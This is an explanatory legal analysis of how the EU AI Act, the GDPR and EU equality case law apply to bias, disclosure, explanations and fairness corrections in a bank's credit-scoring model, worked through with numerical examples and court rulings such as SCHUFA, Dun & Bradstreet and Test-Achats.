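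The test report for the loan model would give figures for men and women. The bank might prefer to report only predictive parity, where the gap is about four percentage points, and not equal opportunity, where it is 15. It would then have to explain why predictive parity is the appropriate measure for lending. If its risk file set a threshold for equal opportunity, it would have to report that result too.

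It is still unclear how much evidence is enough. Deck and colleagues illustrate this with a z-test, which checks whether chance could explain a gap between two groups' acceptance rates. How often the test misses a real gap depends on how many people apply and how many are accepted. In their example of 1,800 men and 200 women, the chance of missing the same gap was six percentage points lower when an employer accepted 780 applicants than when it accepted 980.

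The bank would have a similar problem with smaller gaps. A z-test on 600 men and 400 women easily detects the difference between approval rates of 78% and 51%. But if the women's true rate were 73%, the test would miss the gap more than half the time at the usual 5% significance level. The report should therefore state the smallest gap the test could detect.

### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that is part of the technical documentation. The bank could calculate approval rates for men and women every month. It would have to wait two years to learn which of the approved applicants had defaulted, and it would still not know whether those it refused would have done so. If the monitoring reveals a new risk, Article 9 requires the bank to evaluate it in the risk file.

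Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, finds that the Act has a gap for emergent bias, which develops only when a system is in use. For example, a recession might change who repays while the loan model stays the same. Article 15(4) would not apply, because the model is not learning. Article 72 partly fills this gap, since the monitoring it requires should reveal the change.

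Monitoring is harder for a vendor because it needs data from the banks that use its model. A bank that does not record applicants' sex cannot tell the vendor how the model treats women.

### The deployer's input data

Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data, such as a bank that enters data into a loan model it bought, must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The bank does not have to examine the model's training data.

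The requirement that data be representative makes more sense for the bank's inputs as a whole than for one person's loan application. Suppose the model uses length of employment, and the bank's software leaves this field blank for anyone on parental leave. The vendor's training data may be sound, but the model will still score many women on incomplete information. The bank could prevent this by recording how its data fields correspond to the model's inputs, and by testing whether values are missing more often for women than for men. Its responsibility is smaller for data it doesn't control, such as a score supplied directly by a credit agency.

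Parliament had proposed that a contract could make the deployer responsible for breaches of Article 10 if only the deployer held the data and the provider could not get access to them. The final Article 10 has no such rule, so a provider that cannot see its customers' data remains responsible for meeting the data requirements.

### Whether Article 10 covers only inputs

Meding argues that most fairness research concerns model outputs, while Article 10(2)(f) and (g) apply to training, validation and testing data. Measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds compare a finished model's outputs across groups of people, so in Meding's view they do not apply directly to the Article 10 duties. Meding adds that researchers have paid less attention to finding and correcting bias in the data themselves.

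Under this reading, a bank could examine its data carefully and then introduce bias through its choice of model or cutoff. Article 10 would not cover the resulting difference in approvals, and Article 15(4) would cover it only if the model kept learning. A woman refused a loan would have to rely on equality law. The reading could also restrict harmonised standards, including the one on bias that is still in draft. Meding notes that a standard may not be able to require tests of outputs if the Act requires only tests of data.

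The wording of Article 10 partly supports Meding's reading, because it refers to examining datasets. But a provider must look for biases that are *likely to lead to* discrimination, which it can hardly do without knowing how a model uses the data. Meding acknowledges that predicting the individual outputs of large models may be impossible. The task is much easier for a loan model, since the bank can train the model and count its decisions. The Act also defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of the system's performance, which involves its outputs. Deck and colleagues read Article 10 more broadly than Meding and discuss which fairness metrics would be appropriate under it.

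Other parts of the Act more clearly cover the system itself. Article 9 concerns the risks that the system poses to fundamental rights and requires testing it. Annex IV requires metrics for discriminatory impacts. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must, when appropriate, state how the system performs for specific groups. A bank, for example, cannot report how well its model works for women without measuring the model's outputs.

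However, none of these provisions sets a maximum gap. Meding points out that Article 13 at most obliges providers to document results, not to correct anything. Article 9 requires corrective measures but leaves providers much freedom to decide what is acceptable. The most plausible reading is that a bank must measure unequal outcomes and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, but need not achieve equality on any particular measure. This fits Kgomosotho's (2025) conclusion in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* that the Act's technical rules on bias support EU equality law and do not replace it. Deman reaches a similar conclusion.

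### What faulty data do to outcomes

Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues show why the likely effect of a bias is hard to judge from the data alone. The team took five tables of personal data and two sets of medical images, removed members of a disadvantaged group or changed the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and trained each model ten times.

The table shows the average equal opportunity gap. The last column gives the strength of the proxies, measured by the AUC of a second model that infers a person's group from the other inputs.

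| Dataset and characteristic | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| US census income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| US communities and crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| US employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
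| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight rows, census income by sex and the chest X-rays. Changing a fifth of the favourable labels did so in four rows, and changing all of them did so in six. The two remaining rows were COMPAS and the employment data, which have the weakest proxies. The wrong labels also had less effect on the gap when the researchers removed the strongest proxies one at a time.

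So the same fault can be serious in one dataset and barely visible in another. A provider that found wrong labels for women in its records could not judge their effect from the number of errors. It would have to check how easily the model can identify women and then measure the results.

But a small gap can hide harm to both groups. In the employment, COMPAS and German credit data, wrong labels for the disadvantaged group also reduced correct favourable predictions for the advantaged group. A model that cannot easily distinguish the groups applies what it has learned from the wrong labels to everyone. If this happened to the loan model, creditworthy men and women would both lose loans, and the bank would miss this if it looked only at the gap between them.

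The German credit data are the closest to the bank's case but among the least reliable here. The gap in the undamaged version averaged 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between runs. The general result about labels does not depend on this dataset.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using these results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, good-quality data on disadvantaged groups for testing first. This would also help a bank produce the figures that Annex IV requires.

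### Data bias profiles

Ceccon and colleagues also propose a **data bias profile**, a short summary of a dataset that a provider could include in its Article 10 file. It consists of three measures:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. With 600 men and 400 women, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- **Proxy strength** is the figure in the last column above.
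- **Separation difference** is meant to reveal wrong labels. It compares how well a model ranks people who repaid above people who defaulted, within and across the groups.

For the separation difference, let *A*ₘᵥᵥ be the chance that the model ranks a man who repaid above a woman who defaulted, and *A*ᵥᵥₘ the chance that it ranks a woman who repaid above a man who defaulted. *A*ₘ and *A*ᵥᵥ are the corresponding chances when both people are men or both are women. Then:

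separation difference = ½ × [(*A*ₘᵥᵥ − *A*ᵥᵥₘ) + (*A*ₘ − *A*ᵥᵥ)]

The loan figures give only approvals and refusals, so two people with the same decision count as a tie, worth half. *A*ₘᵥᵥ is then 0.875 and *A*ᵥᵥₘ is 0.725, while *A*ₘ and *A*ᵥᵥ are both 0.8. The separation difference is ½ × (0.15 + 0) = 0.075. The model ranks borrowers equally well within each sex, but it is better at ranking a good male borrower above a bad female one than a good female borrower above a bad male one.

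When the researchers added one kind of fault to a dataset, the matching measure usually rose and the other two stayed fairly stable. The main exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference hardly changed when they added wrong labels. Providers can calculate all three measures without a separate, unbiased dataset, but they need to know each person's group.

The profile can also help a provider choose a measure under Article 10(2)(g). In the census income data, marital status had strong proxies and signs of label bias, and removing the input most closely related to it greatly reduced the unfairness. The same step made almost no difference in the employment data, where the proxies were weak. A bank with a high separation difference should check its labels before it collects more records of the same kind.

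Ceccon and colleagues describe the profile as a prototype. It has no thresholds for when a bias is excessive, and it handles only two groups at a time. They also concede that it may be impossible to distinguish faulty data from accurate data about groups that really differ. The loan example has this problem, because its separation difference is above zero even though every repayment outcome in it is correct by assumption. A bank that took the figure as proof of biased labels might start changing accurate records. Before changing any, it would have to check a sample of the original loan files to see whether its staff had recorded defaults in the same way for women and men.

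## What must be disclosed and explained

A bank may know from its own tests that its loan model turns down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, while the women it turns down usually know only that they didn't get the loan. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act both give them some right to find out more.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice treats the article as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the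 company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also gives anyone who has been subject to such a decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in Recital 71, which is not binding.

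The word "solely" caused a second problem. In consumer credit, an agency often calculates the score and a lender makes the decision. The agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

### SCHUFA and the status of a score

The Court dealt with this problem in December 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked for information about the data and the score, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms. It refused to reveal the inputs and their weights, which it called trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

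The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case said that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant would get no explanation from either company, because the lender generally does not have the information.

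A credit agency in this position therefore has to answer requests under Article 15(1)(h) itself. It also needs one of the three exceptions to score people at all. The ruling does not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. If a lender treats the score as one factor among several and often departs from it, the agency can still argue that Article 22 does not apply.

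### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the refusal was hard to understand. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information. When she tried to enforce that decision, another court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

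In case C-203/22, on automated credit assessment, the CJEU held that the company must explain to the woman it assessed "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must let her tell which of her data the company used and how. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must also enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

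A company cannot refuse to disclose information simply by calling its method a trade secret. *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (MLex, 2025) explains that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The authority or court can examine the information without showing it to the person who requested it. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the EU's top court found that such a rule conflicts with the GDPR. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen also covers this part of the ruling.

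After these two judgments, a scoring company can't just reply that it "considers payment history, income and other factors". It has to identify the data it used about the person and explain how those data led to the person's score, but it does not have to hand over its source code. The Court's position did not appear to have changed by November 2026, when Grazioso and colleagues still cited Dun & Bradstreet as the authority on Article 15(1)(h).

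### Who learns what under the AI Act

The AI Act covers more systems than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. But most of the information the Act requires goes to authorities and business customers, partly because the Act has its origins in product law. Meding notes that the Commission's original drafts contained no explicit rights for individuals.

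| Who | What they get | Provision | Results for men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation, and logs on request | Articles 11 and 12 | Yes |
| Deployers | Instructions for use | Article 13 | "When appropriate" |
| The public | An entry in an EU database | Article 49 | Only if the published instructions include them |
| Affected people | A notice, and an explanation on request | Articles 26(11) and 86 | No |

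The technical documentation is the fullest source of information because it includes the metrics for discriminatory impacts that Annex IV requires. The provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. For a loan model, a useful log would record each application's inputs and score, the model version, and whether a loan officer overruled the model. Comparing results for men and women would also require linking the log to applicants' sex.

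Providers and deployers normally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law requires. An employer that uses a CV filter might delete its logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer, so the evidence could be gone before rejected candidates suspect a pattern in the rejections.

Equality bodies can also obtain the documentation under Article 77. Since the Omnibus, they must send these requests to the market surveillance authority, which can get the documents from the provider or deployer. According to Recital 36 of the Omnibus, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly. They must keep what they receive under Article 77 confidential, so a refused applicant cannot count on them to pass it on.

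Deployers get instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances in which it could endanger fundamental rights. The instructions must also cover the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and its ability to provide information that helps explain its output "where applicable". A vendor might rely on "when appropriate" to leave out results for women, but that would be hard to defend for a credit model, especially if the vendor's own documentation contains the figures.

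It would help a bank to know that the model approved 90% of the men and 75% of the women who would have repaid, whereas a statement that the model was "tested for bias" would be useless. If the bank built the model itself, the instructions are mainly for its own loan officers.

Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market or into service. Under Annex VIII, each entry includes a short description of the system's inputs and operating logic. It also includes the instructions for use, except for systems used in law enforcement or migration. The public could therefore see results for women if the provider included them in the instructions.

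Public authorities must also register that they use a system. Private deployers don't have to, so someone refused a loan may find a vendor's credit model in the database without learning whether her bank uses it.

Article 26(11) requires deployers, such as banks, of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The article doesn't specify how detailed the notice must be. According to Recital 93, the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

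### Why human oversight depends on this information

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, notice anomalies, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

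An explanation is most useful for catching errors in individual cases. A loan officer who sees only "422 points, refuse" has little basis for overseeing the decision. If the screen also shows the cutoff and the inputs that lowered the score, she can check whether the applicant really missed a payment or someone entered a missed payment by mistake.

Results for groups are less useful to the loan officer. Suppose the instructions include the loan model's gap between creditworthy men and women. Of the 196 women the model refuses, 60 (31%) would have repaid, compared with 48 of the 132 refused men (36%). A refused woman is therefore slightly less likely to be creditworthy than a refused man, and the loan officer cannot tell which women the model has misjudged. The gap is a reason for the provider to improve the model rather than for loan officers to overrule it case by case.

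Deman also cites research finding that people generally supervise automated systems poorly because of automation bias, alert fatigue and their own biases. A badly designed interface can make over-reliance worse.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation from the deployer. Several conditions have to be met.

First, the deployer must have made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded, and so are systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. The output does not have to be the sole basis, so the right still applies when a loan officer is involved. Deman considers it unclear whether "on the basis of" also covers decisions made without any human involvement. It would be odd if full automation gave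 people less protection, and the GDPR would usually cover such decisions anyway.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, one that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Refusing an ordinary loan should usually be significant enough. The words "they consider" suggest that she can get the explanation without first proving the harm. That makes sense if the explanation is meant to help her find out whether she has a claim, but Deman notes uncertainty about how much her own view counts.

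If these conditions are met, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not define "main elements". One legal commentary that Deman cites counts the type of algorithm, the training data and the weight of each input among them. An applicant who received all of this might understand the decision less well than one who received a short list of reasons. For a loan, the most sensible reading is that the bank must give the score and the cutoff, say what the loan officer did, and name the facts that affected the result most.

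The duty to explain falls on the deployer alone, even if a vendor designed the model and chose its inputs. A bank that buys a model can explain only what the vendor's instructions and software allow, so it should make sure before buying that the software can produce reasons for individual decisions.

EU or national law may exclude or restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86, and the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. If a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the applicant should therefore rely on the GDPR first. Article 86 matters most where a person really makes the decision and considers the score as only one factor.

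Article 86 adds even less for the bank's consumer loan applicants, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives them many of the same protections. Under the directive, which member states have had to apply since November 2026, consumers can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment isn't fully automated. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review of the decision. Article 86 will probably be more useful to job applicants and people who claim benefits.

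### When Article 86 starts to apply

The amended Article 113, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 11 to 14 and Article 26, which therefore apply to loan models from 2 December 2027. Article 49 is in Section 5 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so both apply from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the same date for Article 86.

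Article 86's earlier start date probably does not help applicants. Article 86 covers high-risk systems, and Article 6(2) makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. Article 6(2) is in Section 1, so it does not apply until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

The grace period in Article 111(2) is harder to get around because it covers the whole Act except the bans in Article 5 and applies to deployers as well as providers. If the cut-off date for a loan model is 2 December 2027, every loan model now in use is exempt from Article 86 at least until then, and a private bank's model could stay exempt indefinitely.

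The cut-off date is open to some dispute because Article 111(2) refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", but the chapter's sections start on different dates, and Section 4 has applied since August 2025. The Omnibus recital on the grace period supports the later date. Until then, an applicant should rely on the GDPR and, for consumer credit, on the national law that implements the 2023 directive.

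### One refusal explained

Suppose a bank uses a simple scoring formula:

points = 300 + 5 × income in thousands of euros − 40 × missed payments + 3 × years in current job

A bank approves loan applications that score at least 430 points. An applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has been in her job for four years. Her score is 300 + 150 − 40 + 12 = 422, so the bank refuses the loan.

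A **contribution explanation** shows how much each input raised or lowered the score compared with a reference point. Here the reference point is the bank's average applicant, who would score 478:

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 36 | −30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −20 |
| Years in job | 4 | 6 | −6 |
| Total points | 422 | 478 | −56 |

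A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant is eight points short. She would have scored 430 with an income of €31,600, or 462 without the missed payment, and either score would have been enough.

The bank could put both kinds of explanation in a short letter:

> Our model gave your application 422 points, and we approve applications with 430 or more. Compared with our average applicant, you lost 30 points for your income, 20 for a missed payment and 6 for your time in your job. You would have qualified with an income of €31,600 or without the missed payment. A loan officer reviewed the score and agreed with it.

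This would probably satisfy both Dun & Bradstreet and Article 86. The applicant can check the facts and knows what might help if she applies again. Not every counterfactual would help her reapply, because she cannot undo a missed payment, for example. The bank might also change its formula or cutoff before she reaches the higher income.

The contributions depend on the reference point. Suppose the average female applicant earns €30,000, has missed 0.5 payments and has been in her job for three years, which gives her 439 points. Compared with her, the applicant loses nothing for income, loses 20 points for the missed payment and gains three for her time in the job. The most important reason in the letter would disappear, although the formula and the decision would stay the same. A bank should therefore say whom it is comparing the applicant with.

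### Why the letter cannot show discrimination

Imagine two banks that use this formula, each with 600 male and 400 female applicants. At the first bank, men and women both earn €36,000 on average. At the second, men earn €40,000 and women €30,000, so the overall average is again €36,000. The other averages are the same at both banks.

The applicant would get the same letter from either bank. Her contributions depend on her own data, the formula and the overall averages, and her counterfactuals depend only on her own data, the formula and the cutoff. But at the second bank, women score 50 points lower than men on average because of income alone, so that bank would normally refuse a larger share of women. A man with the same income, missed payments and years in his job would also get the same letter, which could make the system look fair.

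The applicant can still use the letter to begin a discrimination claim. The letter shows that the bank counts years in the current job, which may disadvantage women who have taken career breaks. She can challenge this criterion as indirect discrimination, but she needs approval rates or similar evidence about other applicants. Neither Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the Act entitles her to that evidence.

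Deman reaches a similar conclusion about claims of algorithmic discrimination in general. The technical evidence is often confidential, Article 77 gives only public bodies access to it, and few claimants can afford an expert to analyse it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped somewhat. It provided for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and to presume that a defendant who disobeyed had broken the rules. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

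### Explanations of complex models

The contributions in the letter are exact because the formula adds up its inputs. In many credit models, the effect of one input also depends on another, which makes it less clear how much each contributed to the score. Suppose the bank deducts another 20 points from anyone who has missed at least one payment *and* has been in their job for less than five years. The applicant's score falls to 402.

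If we start from the average applicant and change the missed payment first and the years in the job second, the extra deduction appears at the second step, so the job seems to lower the score by 26 points and the missed payment by 20. In the opposite order, the job lowers it by 6 points and the missed payment by 40. A widely used method called SHAP averages the results over all possible orders, which would give −16 for the job, −30 for the missed payment and −30 for income. This is a reasonable way to divide the points, but it is a convention, and another method could produce a different main reason for the same refusal.

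The calculation also becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, because 30 inputs can be changed or left unchanged in about a billion combinations. Some types of model allow a shortcut, but for others the software has to use a sample of the combinations, so two runs may give slightly different reasons. Counterfactuals are difficult because a complex model may allow thousands of changes that would reverse a refusal, and the bank decides which to mention.

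Deman reported in 2026 that critics have found explanation tools inconsistent for similar inputs and sensitive to very small changes in the data, which makes them easier to manipulate. Two applicants with almost the same finances could get different reasons for being refused. Deman does not measure how often this happens, and it probably varies widely between models and tools. A bank can test its own system by changing an applicant's income by a few euros and checking whether the main reasons stay the same.

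Developers can also manipulate explanations deliberately. Many explanation tools work by feeding the model artificial applicants and observing its outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can detect many of these artificial cases and treat them differently from real ones. Their models discriminated against real people while the tools identified harmless inputs as the main reasons.

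These weaknesses matter legally because the Court requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied". A plausible list of reasons that does not match the model would not meet that standard, even if the applicant could easily understand it. Deman questions whether the most opaque models can comply with Articles 13 and 86, although the Act doesn't ban them. A bank could avoid much of the problem by using a model simple enough to explain exactly, like the points formula. Before choosing a model, it can test on its own loan records whether the simpler one would be less accurate.

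## Whether correcting a model is itself lawful

A bank that lowers its cutoff for women approves some women whose scores would get a man refused. EU law protects men from sex discrimination too, so a correction meant to prevent discrimination could itself be discriminatory. Since about 2020, lawyers have increasingly discussed such corrections as "algorithmic positive action", after the legal term for measures that help a disadvantaged group make up for past discrimination. The label matters because the Court of Justice allows such preferential treatment only within narrow limits.

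Poe (2023), in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, argues that many corrections systematically favour one group at another's expense. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, argue that many corrections only prevent discrimination the model would otherwise cause. The Court of Justice had not ruled on a corrected prediction model when these papers were written, so both rely mainly on older cases about jobs and insurance.

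### Using sex in the data, in training or in the decision

The legal risk depends largely on when the bank uses people's sex. Reweighing, a form of pre-processing, uses the sex of past borrowers to decide how much each record counts in training. The finished model does not use a new applicant's sex, so a man and a woman with the same inputs get the same score. A refused man therefore cannot point to a woman who was like him in every other respect and got the loan.

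Weerts and colleagues cite the American legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that such strategies remove bias from a process that would otherwise be unfair. One example is oversampling, where the developer makes a small group's records count more in training. This may make a model more accurate for women without making it less accurate for men, in which case no man has been disadvantaged.

The defence is weaker for the bank's loan model, whose records are correct by assumption. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that changing the sample by group can distort scores when base rates differ, as reweighing would here. Poe considers it preferential treatment to remove group differences while disregarding base rates, whether before, during or after training. The bank chose its weights because of sex, so a man refused a loan might also cite CHEZ, where the Court said that a neutral-looking practice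 is direct discrimination if a company introduced it for reasons related to a protected characteristic.

The bank has a reasonable answer. An employer who drops a neutral criterion that disadvantages one group also acts with that group in mind, yet Poe counts this as a "soft" measure rather than preferential treatment. If a bank may stop counting years in the current job because this hurts women who took career breaks, it is hard to see why it may not train a model to give that input less weight. The argument gets weaker the further the new weights depart from what predicts repayment.

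In-processing raises the same issues if the bank uses sex only during training, as in adversarial or constrained training without sex as an input. If sex is an input, the model can score a man and a woman differently even if they are otherwise identical. Weerts and colleagues think this may sometimes be lawful, since a medical model might need to know a patient's sex because heart disease can present differently in women. They also cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that a model can use a criterion for only one group if the criterion predicts well only for that group. For example, a credit model might count part-time work only against men because part-time work predicts default only among men, though the men who lost points would probably object.

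Adding a fixed bonus to women's scores is much riskier. Weerts and colleagues expect that a court would almost certainly find unequal treatment unless sex itself causes the difference in repayment, even if the bonus makes the scores more accurate.

Separate cutoffs, a form of post-processing, have the same effect as a fixed bonus. Under the earlier points formula, an applicant with 422 points fell short of the cutoff of 430. If the bank lowered the cutoff for women to 415, a woman with 422 points would get the loan, while a man with the same income, missed payments and years in his job would not. To explain his refusal properly, the bank would have to tell him which cutoff it had applied and why.

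### Test-Achats and a lower cutoff for women

The closest precedent concerns insurance. Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113 prohibits insurers from using sex in a way that leads to different premiums and benefits for individuals. Article 5(2) let member states permit proportionate differences if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining risk factor. Belgium did so for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the law.

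In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (March 2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared Article 5(2) of the directive invalid from 21 December 2012. The Court reasoned that the directive treats men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's aim and was incompatible with Articles 21 and 23 of the Charter.

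In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Advocate General Kokott (2010) went further than the Court. She accepted that women live longer on average, but pointed out that work, diet, smoking and income also affect life expectancy, and that insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" for these factors because it was easier to record. She considered this incompatible with equal treatment and said that neither convenience nor cost could justify it. Her opinion does not bind courts, but it is the fullest statement of why an accurate statistic about women does not justify treating an individual woman differently.

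*ECJ finally paves the way for unisex premiums and benefits*, a note in the German Law Journal, reads the judgment as treating sex-specific premiums as direct discrimination that cannot be justified. On that reading, a lower cutoff for women is probably unlawful. A loan cutoff is not obviously a "premium" or "benefit" under Article 5, but Article 4 of the same directive bans direct sex discrimination in services generally, including loans, and the man with 422 points was refused because of his sex.

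The bank might reply that its formula undervalues women. Suppose women with 422 points repay as often as men with 430, because years in the current job say little about women who have returned from a career break. The lower cutoff would then correct an error in the score. This is a better argument than the insurers had, since they used sex to charge for a group's risk rather than to correct a mistake. However, the bank would still apply an average for women to every woman, including those who never took a break. It could avoid this by counting total years in work instead of years in the current job. This would also help men who had taken a break, and the bank would not need to know the applicant's sex.

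If women with 422 points repay less often than men with 430, the score has no such error and the lower cutoff for women is a preference. The bank can find out only by comparing repayment among men and women with similar scores, which may mean lending to some people it would normally refuse.

Test-Achats does not prevent a bank from recording sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) let insurers use sex at the aggregate level, for example to set reserves or monitor their mix of customers, as long as individuals' premiums and benefits do not differ by sex. Insurers may also use factors correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". By analogy, a bank may measure approval rates for men and women, and can fairly argue that it may use sex in training a model. The guidelines do not bind the Court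 and were not written for trained models.

### The limits of positive action

Kokott recognised one exception to the ban on direct sex discrimination that might help the bank. It allows specific measures to benefit a disadvantaged group. The Court developed the limits of this exception in employment cases, summarised here from Poe's account.

In Kalanke (1995), a man and a woman applied for the same section manager job at Bremen's parks department. The conciliation board found them equally qualified, and a local law gave priority to women where they were under-represented. The Court held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional" priority went too far, because it aimed for equal results instead of equal opportunities.

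Two years later, in Marschall, the Court accepted a similar rule for promoting German teachers. This rule had a saving clause that let the employer choose an equally qualified man if reasons specific to him tipped the balance in his favour. The Court noted that equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances, because stereotypes often lead employers to prefer the man.

In Badeck (2000), the Court allowed reserved training places for women and guaranteed interviews for qualified women, since neither decides who gets the job. In Abrahamsson (2000), a Swedish university appointed a woman as professor ahead of a man the selection board had ranked higher. The Court rejected the Swedish rules, which allowed this if she was sufficiently qualified and the difference between them was not too great.

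A lower cutoff for women resembles Abrahamsson more than Marschall, because a woman with 422 points gets a loan while a man with 429, who ranks higher on the bank's own measure, does not. Weerts and colleagues conclude that EU law would probably not accept this correction as positive action. They suggest a tie-breaker might be lawful. For example, a hiring system could treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified and prefer those from the under-represented group. A person would still have to review each case and be able to choose the other candidate. An automatic rule would probably be unlawful, and so would a review in which staff simply confirm the result.

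It is unclear how judges would decide when two scores count as equal. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a woman with a score of 0.90 and a man with 0.92. The model's margin of error may be much larger than this difference. A bank that wanted to use a tie-breaker should therefore use measured error to set how close two scores must be to count as equal.

A tie-breaker is also poorly suited to lending. Applicants for one job compete with each other, but a bank without a lending limit compares each applicant only with the cutoff, so there is no tie to break. No man therefore loses a loan when the bank lowers the cutoff for women, which may reduce the damages a man could claim. He can still argue that the bank treated him less favourably than a comparable woman.

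The directives permit member states to adopt positive action but do not directly authorise companies to do so. Weerts and colleagues note that only some national laws extend to private companies. It is also disputed how far the employment cases apply to other fields. A private lender should not rely on positive action unless it can point to a national law that allows it.

### Preventing discrimination or giving preference

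The limits on positive action matter only if a correction gives someone preference. Weerts and colleagues think lawyers who treat every correction as positive action wrongly assume the uncorrected model is neutral. They question this assumption at three stages.

The data may misrepresent people. If a bank's staff recorded women's late payments as defaults but overlooked men's, a model trained on those records would reproduce the staff's discrimination. Correcting the records would not give women an advantage. It would also be much safer than equalising approval rates. Equalising cannot identify the women whose records are wrong, and it may raise women's approval rate by more than the error lowered it. Weerts and colleagues accept that such an overcorrection could count as positive action.

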